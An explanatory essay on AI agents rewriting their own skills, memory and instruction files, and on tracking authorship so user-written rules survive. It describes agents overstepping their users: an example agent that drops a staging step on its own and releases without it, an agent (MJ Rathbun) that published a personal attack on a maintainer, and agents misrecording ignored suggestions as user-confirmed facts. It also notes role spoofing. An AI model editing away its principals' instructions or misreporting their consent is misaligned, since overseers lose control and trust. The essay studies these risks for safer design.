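# Protecting user-written instructions from an AI agent's self-revision

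## How agents rewrite their own instructions

An AI agent is a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows from the programmer Simon Willison. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a web search, a shell command or an edit to a file. The model picks a call, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model then picks the next call. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, such as a user, a developer or an employer.

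An agent's behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and on the text it reads. Much of that text is stored in plain files, which agents are good at editing, and many agents now edit them. Self-revision is any change an agent makes to the stored text or weights that will steer its later behaviour. Some of the text is user-written instructions, which a principal deliberately wrote or knowingly adopted to direct the agent. Other text is agent-written notes, which the agent stored on its own initiative, such as a lesson, a guess at the user's preferences, or a procedure it drafted. The two kinds often end up in the same file.

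### What an agent reads before it acts

Pirch and colleagues trace a typical run. An event arrives, perhaps a message or a scheduled trigger. The runtime, which is the ordinary program around the model, looks up whatever bears on the event and assembles a system prompt, the block of text that stands ahead of the request:

p = f(I, M, T, S, C)

Here I is the agent's identity (its name, manner and standing preferences), M the relevant memory, T the available tools, S the descriptions of installed skills and C the history of the session. The request follows, and then the loop begins. The agent adds every model output and tool result to the same list, which the model takes as input again at each step.

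| Text | Usual author | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent's developer, with material the runtime inserts | At every step |
| Instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | The user, a team or an employer | Mostly at the start of a session |
| Skills | An expert, a stranger on a marketplace, or the agent | A short description first, the body when a task calls for it |
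| Memory | The agent | An index or key facts first, details on demand |
| Conversation history | The user, the agent and its tools | Throughout, until a summary replaces it |

A skill is a file of instructions, often accompanied by scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires it. It resembles a runbook more than a program. Pirch and colleagues point out that the model still chooses which tools to call, so the same skill can lead to different actions in different circumstances.

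Memory is what the agent keeps from one session to the next. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, stores its memory separately from CLAUDE.md, which the user writes. The agent's own notes, called "auto memory", cover the user's role and preferences, corrections, work in progress and where to find things. Both load at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic's documentation describes both as context that the model is not guaranteed to follow. The agent also tidies its notes, and when the memory index nears 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, the software reminds the agent to shorten it and to merge or drop stale entries.

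*How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) makes the usual distinction between skills, which are stable procedures that people change deliberately, and memory, which changes constantly. This distinction no longer holds if the agent edits the skills itself.

### One cycle of revision

Suppose an agent publishes new versions of a company's software. The company is invented, but the arrangement is ordinary enough. Sera (2026), in *Using skills to accelerate OSS maintenance*, describes how OpenAI uses skills for verification and release preparation in two of its own code repositories. The invented release skill has three lines:

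1. Run the tests before tagging.
2. Never deploy on the last working day of the month.
3. Skip staging if the tests pass.

The user wrote the first two lines, and the agent added the third later. Tagging marks a version of the code for release, and deploying makes it available to customers. Staging is a private copy of the live system where a team tries out a release first. The user added the second line because the accounts department closes its books that day and cannot have an outage, but the file doesn't give that reason.

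The agent wrote the third line after carrying out a dozen releases in which the tests passed and staging turned up nothing. It reviewed the record, saw that staging took forty minutes and had never caught a fault, and edited the skill to remove that step. At the next release, it loaded the edited file, read three lines in the same imperative voice, and released to customers straight after testing, without staging.

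Real agents work in much the same way. Hermes, an open-source agent, has a system prompt that instructs it to save any non-trivial workflow for reuse. According to *Skills System*, a guide from its developer, Nous Research, this covers procedures worth repeating, errors the agent found a way around, and cases where the user corrected its approach. A background review can also propose or make changes after a turn, and by default the agent writes them without asking.

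Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, put the cycle into a formula:

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

The agent's state θ consists of its weights, prompts, memory, tools, skills, and workflow structure. τ is the record of what happened, and r is the feedback. Each revision starts from the result of the last one, so a line dropped in one round is missing from the text the agent revises in the next. Lin and colleagues call a system "self-evolving" only if some signal directs its changes, the changes persist across sessions, and the agent decides what to change without human approval at each step. Self-revision also includes edits that an agent drafts and a person approves.

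### Five kinds of revision

The smallest revision is a patch. Hermes's editing tool replaces one passage of text with another and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. If the company renamed its test command, a patch to line 1 would be enough. Nous Research recommends patches over larger edits mainly because they use fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

When an agent rewrites a whole file, the model has to regenerate every line that should stay, so it can drop a line without an explicit deletion step. A reader comparing versions also has far more to check.

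Merging and archiving work on collections of files. An agent that saves a skill for every solved problem soon has dozens of near-duplicates. Nous Research's *Curator* describes a maintenance pass that moves long-unused skills into an archive, from which the user can restore them. A second stage, off by default, uses a model to combine overlapping skills into broader ones. By default, the curator handles only skills marked "agent-created". If someone had put the release skill under the curator's control, merging might have reduced the month-end rule to one bullet in a general deployment guide, or dropped it.

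Compaction replaces a long working history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. Claude Code does this automatically as the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, fills up. Compaction doesn't change the files on disk, and the software rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md afterwards. A rule that the user gave only in conversation isn't reloaded this way, so it can get lost in the summary.

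The last kind changes the weights. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes *SEAL*, in which a model generates its own training material or update instructions and fine-tunes on them. The updated model's task performance is the reward for learning to write better updates. Text edits are easy to reverse if somebody kept the old version, but Lin and colleagues note that weight changes do not allow a precise rollback. An operator with a saved copy can restore the whole old model, but that discards everything useful the model has learned since.

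### Revising with feedback and without it

None of the five kinds specifies how the agent knows that a change is an improvement. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) sorts the possible signals by origin: people's judgments, outcomes in the environment, analyses by other AI models, and feedback mechanisms that change with experience. Stricter methods use the signal to filter changes. For example, according to *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026), *SkillOpt* examines successful and failed runs, proposes small patches to a skill, and keeps those that raise performance on validation tasks.

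In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that when somebody adapts, corrects or shortens a skill, there is often no labelled task or reliable evaluator to judge the result. The model then works from the existing text and its prior knowledge of the topic. In their experiments, repeated rewriting of this kind made expert-written skills less useful. There was reason to expect it to help, since a model might fill gaps and restate a skill in a form that suits it.

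Feedback does not settle the matter either, because it reflects only what is measured. The tests in the release skill are directly relevant to line 1 but irrelevant to line 2, since a deployment on the last working day of the month passes the same tests as it would a day earlier. An agent that scores its revisions by test results and speed would find that deleting line 2 breaks no tests and saves a day's delay every month. It would learn that line 2 is needed only from a user's comment or an accountant's complaint.

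### Warp's review agents

Warp, which makes a terminal and coding environment for developers, uses human comments as the signal for revising its agents' instructions. In Anthropic's May 2026 webinar *How Warp builds self improving agents on Claude*, Warp's founder Zach Lloyd showed internal messages in which staff complained that the company's first code-review agent produced noise and low-quality remarks. The team rewrote the prompt by hand after each batch of bad reviews, which helped somewhat but did not scale. The agent lost engineers' corrections when the session ended.

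The replacement has two skills. A base skill holds the instructions for reviewing code, and the agent loads it whenever a developer submits a change. People respond to the agent's comments where they already work, ideally with reasons. A second agent runs on a schedule with an "improver" skill. It collects the responses, compares them with the first agent's suggestions, and drafts a small edit to the base skill. The draft arrives as a pull request, the standard way programmers propose a change for review. Once a person merges it, the next review uses the new text.

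Lloyd demonstrated the loop on a sibling agent that sorts incoming bug reports. The agent analysed a report well but left off the label "ready to spec", which means contributors can start on a design. A maintainer commented on the report that the label should apply and explained why. The improver found three such comments, edited the skill so that the agent would use the label more readily, and opened a pull request within minutes.

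Warp's *Build a self-improving agent* also tells the improver to update only a companion file for the current repository, not the shared skill. One such file, *review-pr-local*, gives advice for code review in Warp's main repository, such as not asking for extra tests that only vary the inputs. It states that it does not change the core skill's safety and evidence rules.

The case shows that the loop runs in daily use. It is harder to tell how much the loop improves the reviews. Warp tracks figures such as the time to merge a change, but Lloyd acknowledged that people were still judging progress from these themselves. The human checkpoint is also Warp's choice. In *How to build a self-improvement loop for your Skills*, Lloyd mentions that an automated grader can supply the feedback when the goal is clear, and Hermes shows that an agent can save its edits without anyone reviewing them.

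### The same write access

Agents that rewrite their own skills are in demand because skills are useful but need upkeep. Guo and colleagues cite a result on *SkillsBench*, a set of tasks paired with expert-written skills, in which curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points. Public repositories hold millions of skill files. But skills go stale as tools and conventions change, and a skill that helps one model can hurt another. Few people want to maintain their skills by hand or keep giving an agent the same correction.

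The background review in Nous Research's Hermes can patch or rewrite any skill it learns from, including those the user wrote by hand, so that each lesson is recorded in the file that governs the task. The software logs each change, and a user can switch on an approval step. This design has the advantage of keeping instructions consistent. If the test command changes, the correction belongs in line 1 of the release skill, because a separate note elsewhere would leave the agent with two commands and no indication of which is current.

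The permission that lets the agent correct line 1 also lets it remove line 2. If it rewrote the skill for brevity, it could reduce it to "deploy once the tests pass", which is right for most releases but wrong on one day a month. The agent can also change the meaning of the user's instructions without editing them. Line 1 made passing the tests a condition for tagging a release. After the agent added line 3, passing the same tests also became a reason to skip staging. The user never agreed to that, and the tests may be far too limited for it. Taking away the agent's write access would prevent both changes, but the next time the test command changed, the agent would keep running the old one until a person noticed.

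## What makes an instruction the user's own

An agent that treats the user's text differently from its own notes has to tell them apart, often line by line within one file. User-written instructions can include words that somebody else composed, as long as the user has seen and agreed to them. The user must also have meant the text as an instruction, so a complaint to a colleague doesn't count just because the agent can read it. Whose line it is depends on what the user did, not on the line's tone, quality or place in the file.

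### One line, five origins

The rule "Never deploy on the last working day of the month" could have gotten into the release skill's file in several ways.

| How the line got there | Whose line it is |
|---|---|
| The agent saw the user postpone three month-end releases and inferred a rule | The agent's |
| The agent drafted the line, and the user read and accepted it | The user's |
| A setup command generated the file, and the user never opened it | The agent's |
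| The user said it in conversation, and the agent wrote it down | The user's, as far as the record matches what the user said |
| It came with a skill from a marketplace | A third party's, until the user reads and adopts it |

A rule the agent infers is a guess, even when it is a good one. In an example from *HabitusMem* (2026), a memory system that stores beliefs about the user, a user who has repeatedly rejected one brand of wine asks for a bottle without naming a brand. It makes sense for the agent to avoid that brand, but the user has never forbidden it. Chen, Chen and colleagues similarly point out in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) that a user can dislike sales pitches without having authorised an assistant to decline them. The agent should be free to revise its guesses as it learns more.

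An agent's draft becomes the user's own instruction when the user accepts it, because the user sees the wording and deliberately agrees to it. Approval covers only that wording, so if the agent later changes it, the user must approve it again. *EvoAgent* (2026) describes an agent framework that enforces this. The server stores each proposed skill change, shows the user every file it would write, and applies the stored proposal when the user confirms it.

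A user who doesn't respond to an agent's proposal hasn't accepted it, though agents often treat silence as acceptance. Chen and colleagues built 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, and placed them in simulated histories of 18 sessions. In one version the user accepts, and in another the user moves on without answering. When the relevant event comes up later, the agent should act in the first version and ask in the second, and it gets credit only if it does both. Across four small models and six memory conditions, no combination got more than 23% of the pairs right. Even with access to the full conversation, the models scored between 3% and 14%.

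Real users are often vaguer than the ones in these scenarios. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users didn't respond to 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and implicitly accepted 41.3%. Going along with a suggestion is probably enough for the task at hand, but it is too weak to create a standing instruction, because the user may have been focused on something else.

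Generated files are easy to mistake for the user's own writing because they often sit where the user's instructions belong. Claude Code's `/init` command, for example, analyses a codebase and writes a starting CLAUDE.md with build commands, test instructions and conventions. A user who never reads that file hasn't chosen any of its lines, even though they asked for it. Treating those lines as the agent's also does little harm if it turns out to be wrong, because the agent can usually recover a build command from the code, though it could not recover the month-end rule that way.

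When a user gives a spoken correction, the user decides the instruction and the agent only writes it down, but agents change what they write down. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two products that turn conversations into stored facts. One of them turned "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" into "Alice's clearance is admin". Both products recorded hedged remarks of this kind as certain in every test, while a control system that stored each turn word for word never did. Suppose the user says "don't deploy today, accounts are closing the books" and the agent records a rule for every month-end. The user only banned deploying that day, and the agent added the generalisation, so it should store the user's own words alongside its version.

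Third-party text also becomes the user's own only when the user adopts it. A user who reads a downloaded skill and then installs it has adopted its contents. If the user installs it unread, the agent should respect the decision to use the skill, but that decision doesn't make every line the user's wish. Text that the agent merely comes across hasn't been adopted at all. Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is it my preference?* that memory systems readily record a stranger's preferences as the user's, even when the source is clearly labeled. An employer's instruction file is different because the employer is a principal.

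### Keeping a record of authorship

The agent cannot see any of these distinctions in the finished sentence, so it needs provenance, a record of who wrote the text, when, and how it later changed.

The simplest method is to keep the user's instructions and the agent's notes in separate files. Claude Code does this with CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic describes as "instructions you write", and auto memory. The location of a line is therefore good evidence of who wrote it, but it can mislead. If a user says "always use pnpm, not npm", Claude saves this deliberate instruction with its own notes in auto memory unless the user explicitly asks for it to go into CLAUDE.md. A draft generated by `/init` is stored with the user's instructions even if the user hasn't read it. *VISAGENT* (2026), which describes a voice assistant, instead separates preferences the user stated from preferences the system inferred,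 which would correctly classify the pnpm instruction as the user's.

Metadata can correct some of these errors. Claude Code labels each memory file with a type and records when Claude last wrote it. The "feedback" type covers corrections the user gave and approaches the user confirmed. Chen and colleagues keep a ledger that lists each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which passage of dialogue supports it. Fixed rules check the ledger before the agent takes a consequential action. The models had the full conversation with or without the ledger, but making the status explicit and checking it raised the share of correctly handled pairs from 6% to 56% for a DeepSeek model and from 13% to 49% for a Qwen model.

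Labels inside the text are easy to add but may not survive editing. In one experiment in *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026), an agent revising its own files lost a marked table in 20 of 68 accepted edits. After the researchers added a readable comment explaining where the table came from, the agent lost it in 6 of 50. A comment helps, but a record outside the agent's reach is safer. In CLAUDE.md, a note such as "Ana in accounts asked for this" could go in a block-level HTML comment. Claude Code strips these comments before it loads the file as context, so the note would take up no context in ordinary sessions, but Claude would see it when it opened the file with its reading tool to make an edit.

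Version history can trace each line of a file to the change that introduced it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording every addition, change or deletion in a skill library as a commit, a saved version with a timestamp and an author, who may be a human or an agent. Anyone can then look up which commit introduced the month-end rule. The recorded author is wrong, however, if the agent works under the user's account, because its commits then carry the user's name. Even a correct entry shows only who changed the file, so for a rule the user dictated or a draft the user approved, the commit also needs a link to the conversation in which the user did so.

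### Why "the user wrote this" proves nothing

Anyone who can edit a file can type "written by the user" into it. A forged label may be identical to a genuine one, so no model can tell them apart by reading more carefully.

In practice, models are also poor at weighing sources. Kwon gave an access-control agent a stored claim that Alice was an administrator, though she could only view files. When the claim was stated flatly, the five models tested granted 81% of requests. They granted the same share when it was falsely attributed to an authoritative "system of record", but only zero to 40% when it was hedged, depending on the phrase and the model. The agents responded to how confident the claim sounded. Research on roles within a conversation has found a similar problem. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models identify a speaker more by style than by the official tags,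 and *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) finds that imitating both content and structure generally fools them.

An agent can falsely attribute text to the user even when no attacker is involved. Chen and colleagues examined what Hermes and another personal agent, OpenJarvis, had stored about proposals the user had ignored. Of the proposals the agents kept, they recorded between 86% and 100% as confirmed information or facts about the user. An agent that later consulted this memory would find its own suggestions attributed to the user.

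Marking doubtful entries "unverified" does not work reliably. In Kwon's access-control task, the label cut wrongful grants from 77% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made no difference with GPT-4o mini. When the agent could check the stored claim against a reliable staff directory, none of the three models tested made a wrongful grant, and all still approved the legitimate requests. For instructions, the equivalent of that directory is a log that ordinary software writes and the agent cannot alter.

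### Hermes before and after the marker

Hermes, as documented in May 2026, had no such record. It tracked which skills had shipped with it and which the user had installed from its hub, and it counted everything else as "agent-created", including skills the user had written by hand. Nous Research warned users that the curator, Hermes's maintenance pass, could not distinguish hand-written skills from those the agent had written. The curator archived any skill that had gone 90 days without use, so a hand-written skill for an annual audit would have been archived before the next audit. Users could restore it, or pin it in advance, but only if they knew about the problem.

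A field called `created_by` now limits the curator to the agent's own skills, but it came in a later version and doesn't identify who wrote earlier skills. In a sample status report, Nous Research lists 34 of these older skills with no record of who wrote them. The company declines to guess from usage. It says that thousands of patches prove only that the agent maintains a skill, since Hermes constantly edits skills that users wrote.

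Nous Research also cautions that `created_by` is a permission, despite its name. A user can hand a skill over to the curator, and Hermes then writes "agent" into the field even if the user wrote every word. Evidence of authorship has to come from a separate ledger, which names the curator, the agent or the user as the source of each change it records. The ledger covers the agent's edits, the curator's actions and the user's maintenance commands, but not lines the user types in a text editor, so it is weakest for the text that most needs protection. If Hermes fails to write a ledger entry, the change still goes ahead.

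### Who wrote MJ Rathbun's "soul" file

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, who had rejected its code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that keeps a description of an agent's character in a file named SOUL.md. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent's anonymous operator came forward in mid-February and shared the file.

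In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reproduces the agent's instruction file and tries to work out who wrote which lines. Some look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and a line with "amendment" misspelt as "ammendment". Others resemble AI writing, and OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to edit it. The operator does not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely put in several lines at the start and the agent made some edits and additions.

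The operator cannot be verified, and Shambaugh allows that the file may be invented. A comparison with OpenClaw's default file shows which lines are new, but not who added them. Style is weak evidence of authorship, since people paste in AI text and agents can copy human errors. The agent's account was "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." A dated copy of the file after each edit, with the editor's name, would probably have settled who added the new lines.

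### The argument for protection

Knowing whose line it is matters only if the agent should treat the user's lines differently. The argument that it should has four premises:

1. A deliberate instruction is better evidence of what the user wants than the agent's inference.
2. The standard by which the agent judges its edits may leave that want out.
3. The user seldom sees the edit.
4. Asking is cheap.

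So the agent may propose a change to a user-written instruction, but may not make it.

People change their minds, though, and few go back to update a file. *HabitusMem* starts from the observation that preferences shift over time and that an agent can only infer the current ones from what the user has said and done. Six month-end releases approved in a row are sometimes better evidence of what the user wants now than a line written two years ago. But the user may have cleared each of those releases with the accounts department, and the approvals show only what the user accepted on six days, whereas the written line covers every month. The agent's record of what the user agreed to may also be wrong, as the stored proposals in Hermes and OpenJarvis show. The premise is therefore a presumption that weakens as contrary evidence builds up, and such evidence is a good reason to ask the user.

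A prohibition that works leaves hardly any trace, so an agent would have trouble judging it even by a better standard than the second premise assumes. As long as the agent obeys the month-end rule, the accounts department closes its books without an outage and nobody comments. Warp's improver learns from people's comments, but even an agent that learned from every comment would have a record of the rule's drawbacks and none of its benefit. A capable model might correctly guess why the rule exists, but it could not check the guess without asking.

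The claim that users seldom see edits depends most on the product. Claude Code displays messages such as "Saved 2 memories", and Hermes logs its changes. Users can learn from these notices that something changed, but they still have to open the file to see what. MJ Rathbun's soul file included a request to tell the user about any change to it, yet the operator could not say when two of its lines were added. The claim is false at Warp, where a person reads each edit before merging it. But Warp already uses the arrangement the argument recommends, in which the agent proposes changes without making them.

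Asking also has drawbacks. Each question interrupts someone, and a tired user may approve whatever appears, which would hardly count as knowingly adopting it. Some principals don't want to be asked at all. When MJ Rathbun reported comments on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Still, edits to user-written text are only part of what an agent revises, and most of them can wait. The agent can keep following the old line and put several proposals to the user at once. Claude Code's prompt audit works this way. It reports problems in instruction files, suggests edits, and changes nothing until the user asks. The assumption that edits can wait is weakest when an agent runs unattended and meets an instruction it cannot follow, because waiting may mean stopping work.

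A principal can also waive the protection by telling the agent to edit a file freely. That permission needs a known source, like any other instruction. The last line of MJ Rathbun's soul file was "This file is yours to evolve", and OpenClaw's default file contained a similar invitation. An operator who left the default text in place without reading it would not have knowingly given the agent permission to edit the file.

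Under this conclusion, the agent remains free to revise its own notes. But a note can change what the user's instructions mean without editing them, as the line about skipping staging showed. The agent should therefore also have to propose any note that makes an exception to a user-written instruction, such as "The month-end rule does not apply to small fixes".

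## What repeated rewriting removes from expert-written skills

The argument for asking before editing assumes that an agent's own judgement can damage a good instruction. Guo and colleagues tested this directly in November 2026. They found that repeated rewriting made expert-written skills less useful with every model they tried, and that most of what the skills lost was content the models would not have written themselves.

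### Thirty rounds of improvement

The study used six models from four developers: OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Flash. Each model received the text of a skill, a one-sentence topic, and an instruction to identify problems and improve the skill. It had no task to try the skill on, no results and no comments. Each new version became the input to the next round, for thirty rounds. The same model then worked as an agent with the skills it had rewritten, so it could benefit from any wording that suited it.

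Guo and colleagues used three sets of tasks. SkillsBench has 87 tasks in which an agent works through many steps with files and programs, and an automatic test checks the final result. LogicBench (760 logical reasoning questions) and MedCalc-Bench (1,100 medical calculations from patient notes) are simpler because the model reads the skill and answers in one step.

The mean pass rate on SkillsBench fell from 40.2% with the original skills to 25.7% after thirty rewrites. The first rewrite lowered it by 7.1 points, and the first five lowered it by 10.9 in total. Every agent finished at least 10.3 points below its starting level, including MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which gained 2.3 points from its first rewrite but ended 11.5 points down. On LogicBench, mean accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, about what the models scored with no skill. On MedCalc-Bench, it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% they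 scored with no skill.

Agents often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so Guo and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna attempt every SkillsBench task sixteen times with each version. It solved 14 tasks at least once with the original skill and never with the thirtieth rewrite. The reverse happened on 2 tasks.

Few skill files go through thirty unsupervised rewrites, but a single request to tidy up a skill is one round, so the first-round loss is probably the more practical number.

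### Lines the model would have written anyway

Without feedback, a model rewriting a skill relies on its prior, which is what it would write on the topic by itself. To measure this prior, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills of similar length from the same one-sentence topic, without seeing the expert's document.

They then split every expert skill into items, such as list entries, headings, paragraphs and code blocks, which gave 6,605 items on SkillsBench. GPT-5.6-Luna judged how many of the ten self-written skills contained the same content as each item. If none did, the item counted as outside the prior. The judge also compared each item with the rewritten skills. An item survived if its full meaning remained, in any wording, so a firm rule that had become a suggestion counted as lost.

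If a model wrote ten release skills from the topic "publishing new versions of a company's software", all ten would probably tell the agent to run the tests before tagging, but it would be surprising if any mentioned the last working day of the month.

Averaged over models and benchmarks, 23.1% of the items outside the prior survived thirty rounds of rewriting, compared with 84.2% of the items that all ten self-written skills included. At those rates, a file that started with ten items of each kind would keep about two of the unfamiliar items and eight of the familiar ones. Most of the lost items are the ones the expert was needed for, since the agent could have supplied the familiar items without a file. The loss may be hard to notice because about half of the expert's items remain and the model has added text of its own.

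Models differed a good deal on SkillsBench, where Claude Haiku 5.5 kept 37% of the items outside its prior and Qwen3.8-Flash kept 6%. GPT-6.1-Sol solved more tasks than GPT-5.6-Luna but kept a smaller share of these items (7% against 10%), so a stronger model was not necessarily safer. Having a different model do the rewriting may not help much either, because 82% of the items outside one model's prior were also outside another's, compared with 48% expected by chance.

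Lost items rarely came back. Of the items a model lost in its first rewrite, only 6% of those outside the prior were in the skill again after thirty rounds, compared with 30% of the others. A model that had lost the month-end rule, for example, would have nothing to reconstruct it from.

### How much a model's own skill is worth

Moving an expert-written skill toward the model's own version can do harm, because that version can be worse than no skill. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%, across 18 combinations of model and agent software. For three of those combinations, an agent also wrote its own skills for each task type, and a fresh session attempted the task with only those skills. Pass rates were 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower than with no skill, while curated skills added between 18.2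 and 24.8 points for the same agents.

The comparison reflects more than the quality of the text. In the records, Li and colleagues found some content that was confidently wrong, but also skills that the solving agent never opened and cases where writing the skill took the place of work on the task. Still, the benefit of curated skills varied by field in a way that fits the account by Guo and colleagues. Curated skills raised scores by 28.8 points on natural science tasks and 9.7 points on mathematics tasks, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how well a model's training already covers the field.

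### Putting the lost lines back

Rewritten skills differ from the originals in many ways, so the lost items might have contributed little to the lower scores. Guo and colleagues therefore restored lost items to the skills from round thirty. They first removed any sentence that carried a weakened or altered version of a lost item, so that the restored skill would not contradict itself. Then they made three versions: one with the items outside the prior restored, one with the other lost items restored, and one with all lost items restored.

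| Benchmark | Original skill | After thirty rewrites | Items outside the prior restored | Other lost items restored | All lost items restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2% | 25.7% | 34.5% | 30.1% | 35.8% |
| LogicBench | 86.2% | 71.4% | 80.4% | 75.0% | 80.6% |
| MedCalc-Bench | 89.7% | 78.7% | 83.1% | 80.0% | 84.4% |

On SkillsBench, restoring the lost items outside the prior recovered 8.8 points, and restoring the other lost items recovered 4.4. Restoring all the lost items recovered little more than 8.8 points, even though it put back more text. Agents still scored 4.4 points lower than with the original skills, so something else in the rewrites must also have done harm, perhaps the material the models had added.

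Guo and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment and got a matching result. They deleted a little under a quarter of the text from the original skills and tested two models. Deleting items outside the prior lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points on average, while deleting about the same number of words from the other items raised it by only 0.6 points.

### Marking lines without changing them

If these items carry much of a skill's value, an agent might do better by paying more attention to them. SkillDiff, a method from the same study, finds the items outside the prior as described above, with ten self-written skills and a judge. It puts a bold "FOCUS" tag on each item and adds a note near the top with an instruction for the agent to include the tagged items in its plan as written and not simplify them into a generic approach. SkillDiff leaves the skill's own words unchanged, so removing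 the tags and the note restores the original file exactly.

SkillDiff raised the SkillsBench pass rate of all six agents, by 4.8 points on average. Most gained between 1.1 and 5.7 points, and GPT-5.6-Luna gained 12.6. This suggests that agents overlook unusual instructions when they act, much as they drop such instructions when they rewrite skills.

SkillDiff would protect a user's text imperfectly, though, because it selects unusual lines regardless of who wrote them. In the release skill, it would probably tag both the month-end rule and "Skip staging if the tests pass", which the agent added from its own experience and which few models would write from the topic alone. It would leave "Run the tests before tagging" untagged, although the user wrote it. A record of authorship would correctly identify the author of all three lines.

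### Why rewriting drifts toward the prior

Researchers on language and culture have studied this kind of chain for decades as iterated learning. One learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis, and produces new data for the next learner, who does the same. Griffiths and Kalish proved the central result in 2007, as *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts. A chain of Bayesian learners converges to their prior, whatever data it started from.

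The core of the proof is short. A learner who sees data d adopts hypothesis h with probability

p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)

and then produces data for the next learner according to p(d | h). Suppose the hypotheses in one generation already follow the prior p(h). The data they produce then follow p(d), and the chance that the next learner adopts some hypothesis h′ is

Σ p(h′ | d) p(d) = Σ p(d | h′) p(h′) = p(h′)

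where both sums run over all possible data. The prior reproduces itself, so a chain that reaches it stays there. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) turns this into a measuring tool, by running such a chain on a language model for long enough and reading the model's prior off the results.

People behave similarly. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* also describes a 2007 experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which each participant learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Within one to four generations, the answers had settled into a straight rising line, whatever the starting relationship.

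Rewriting moved the skills toward the prior, as the theory predicts, but they did not reach it. Guo and colleagues measured how far each skill's vocabulary lay from that of the self-written skills, on a scale where 1 means as close as the self-written skills are to one another. The original skills averaged 1.37. The average fell to 1.19 by round five and was 1.22 after round thirty. The theorem assumes that each learner draws a fresh hypothesis from the data, but a model that sees the previous version can copy much of it. On SkillsBench, the first rewrite removed about half of the items outside the prior. At that rate, about one in a billion would have survived thirty rounds, but 19% did. Evidently, some unusual lines are copied quite reliably once they survive the early rounds.

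The pass rate kept falling after the distance from the expert's text levelled off, so a reviewer couldn't rely on overall similarity to spot the damage. A file can lose the one line a task depends on while that distance barely changes.

### From an expert's knowledge to a user's rules

The skills in this study held expert knowledge, such as which tool to use or which mistake to avoid. A user's personal rules probably also lie mostly outside the model's prior, though this is an inference. Many depend on private facts, and a model with no information about this company's accounts department has no basis for writing the month-end rule. Users also tend to write a rule after the agent has done something they didn't want, and they have less reason to write one the agent would have followed anyway.

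Some user-written rules, such as "run the tests", are clearly already in the model's prior. Others resemble a familiar rule, and repeated rewriting could turn them into it. For example, many teams avoid releasing on Fridays, so a model might well rewrite the month-end rule as advice against releasing before a weekend.

The closest evidence comes from a side experiment on τ²-bench, where the agent serves airline or retail customers under a written policy. Two models rewrote the policies for thirty rounds. GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6%, and GPT-6.1-Sol's from 72.6% to 18.9%. These drops were much larger than on SkillsBench, even though the rewrites kept more of the items outside the prior (45% and 66%). Losing a rule may lower the pass rate more than losing a tip, because a rule decides how the agent should handle a whole class of requests. Restoring the lost items that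 were outside the prior raised the pass rates to 48.2% and 37.8%, while restoring the other lost items did not help. These numbers are rough because there were only two policies. When GPT-5.6-Luna repeated the rewriting in ten separate chains, the share it kept ranged from 9% to 51%.

Guo and colleagues measured whether agents completed tasks, which is different from whether they followed the user's instructions. An agent can complete its task perfectly while breaking a user's rule against deploying on the last working day of the month. The figures on surviving items are more relevant to a user because they measure whether the content was still in the file, regardless of what the tests covered.

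Those figures come from a model's labels, which Guo and colleagues checked on 20 tasks. GPT-6.1-Sol, as a second judge, agreed with the first on 87.2% of the labels for rewritten skills. The gap in losses between items outside the prior and the rest was 49.5 points under the original judge, 52.5 under GPT-6.1-Sol and 40.7 under Claude Haiku 5.5. When the original text was presented as the rewrite, neither GPT judge reported any loss. The judges did not assess whether changes were improvements, so some of the lost items may have been errors that a model was right to correct.

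The prompt matters too, because an instruction to identify problems implies that some exist. A request to update the test command and leave everything else alone might remove far less, but the study did not test this.

### Rewriting with feedback

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) treats a skill somewhat like the weights of a model in training. One model uses the current skill on a batch of tasks, 40 by default. A second model analyzes the successes and failures and proposes additions, deletions and replacements. The system ranks these proposals and applies only the best, at most four by default, to make a candidate skill.

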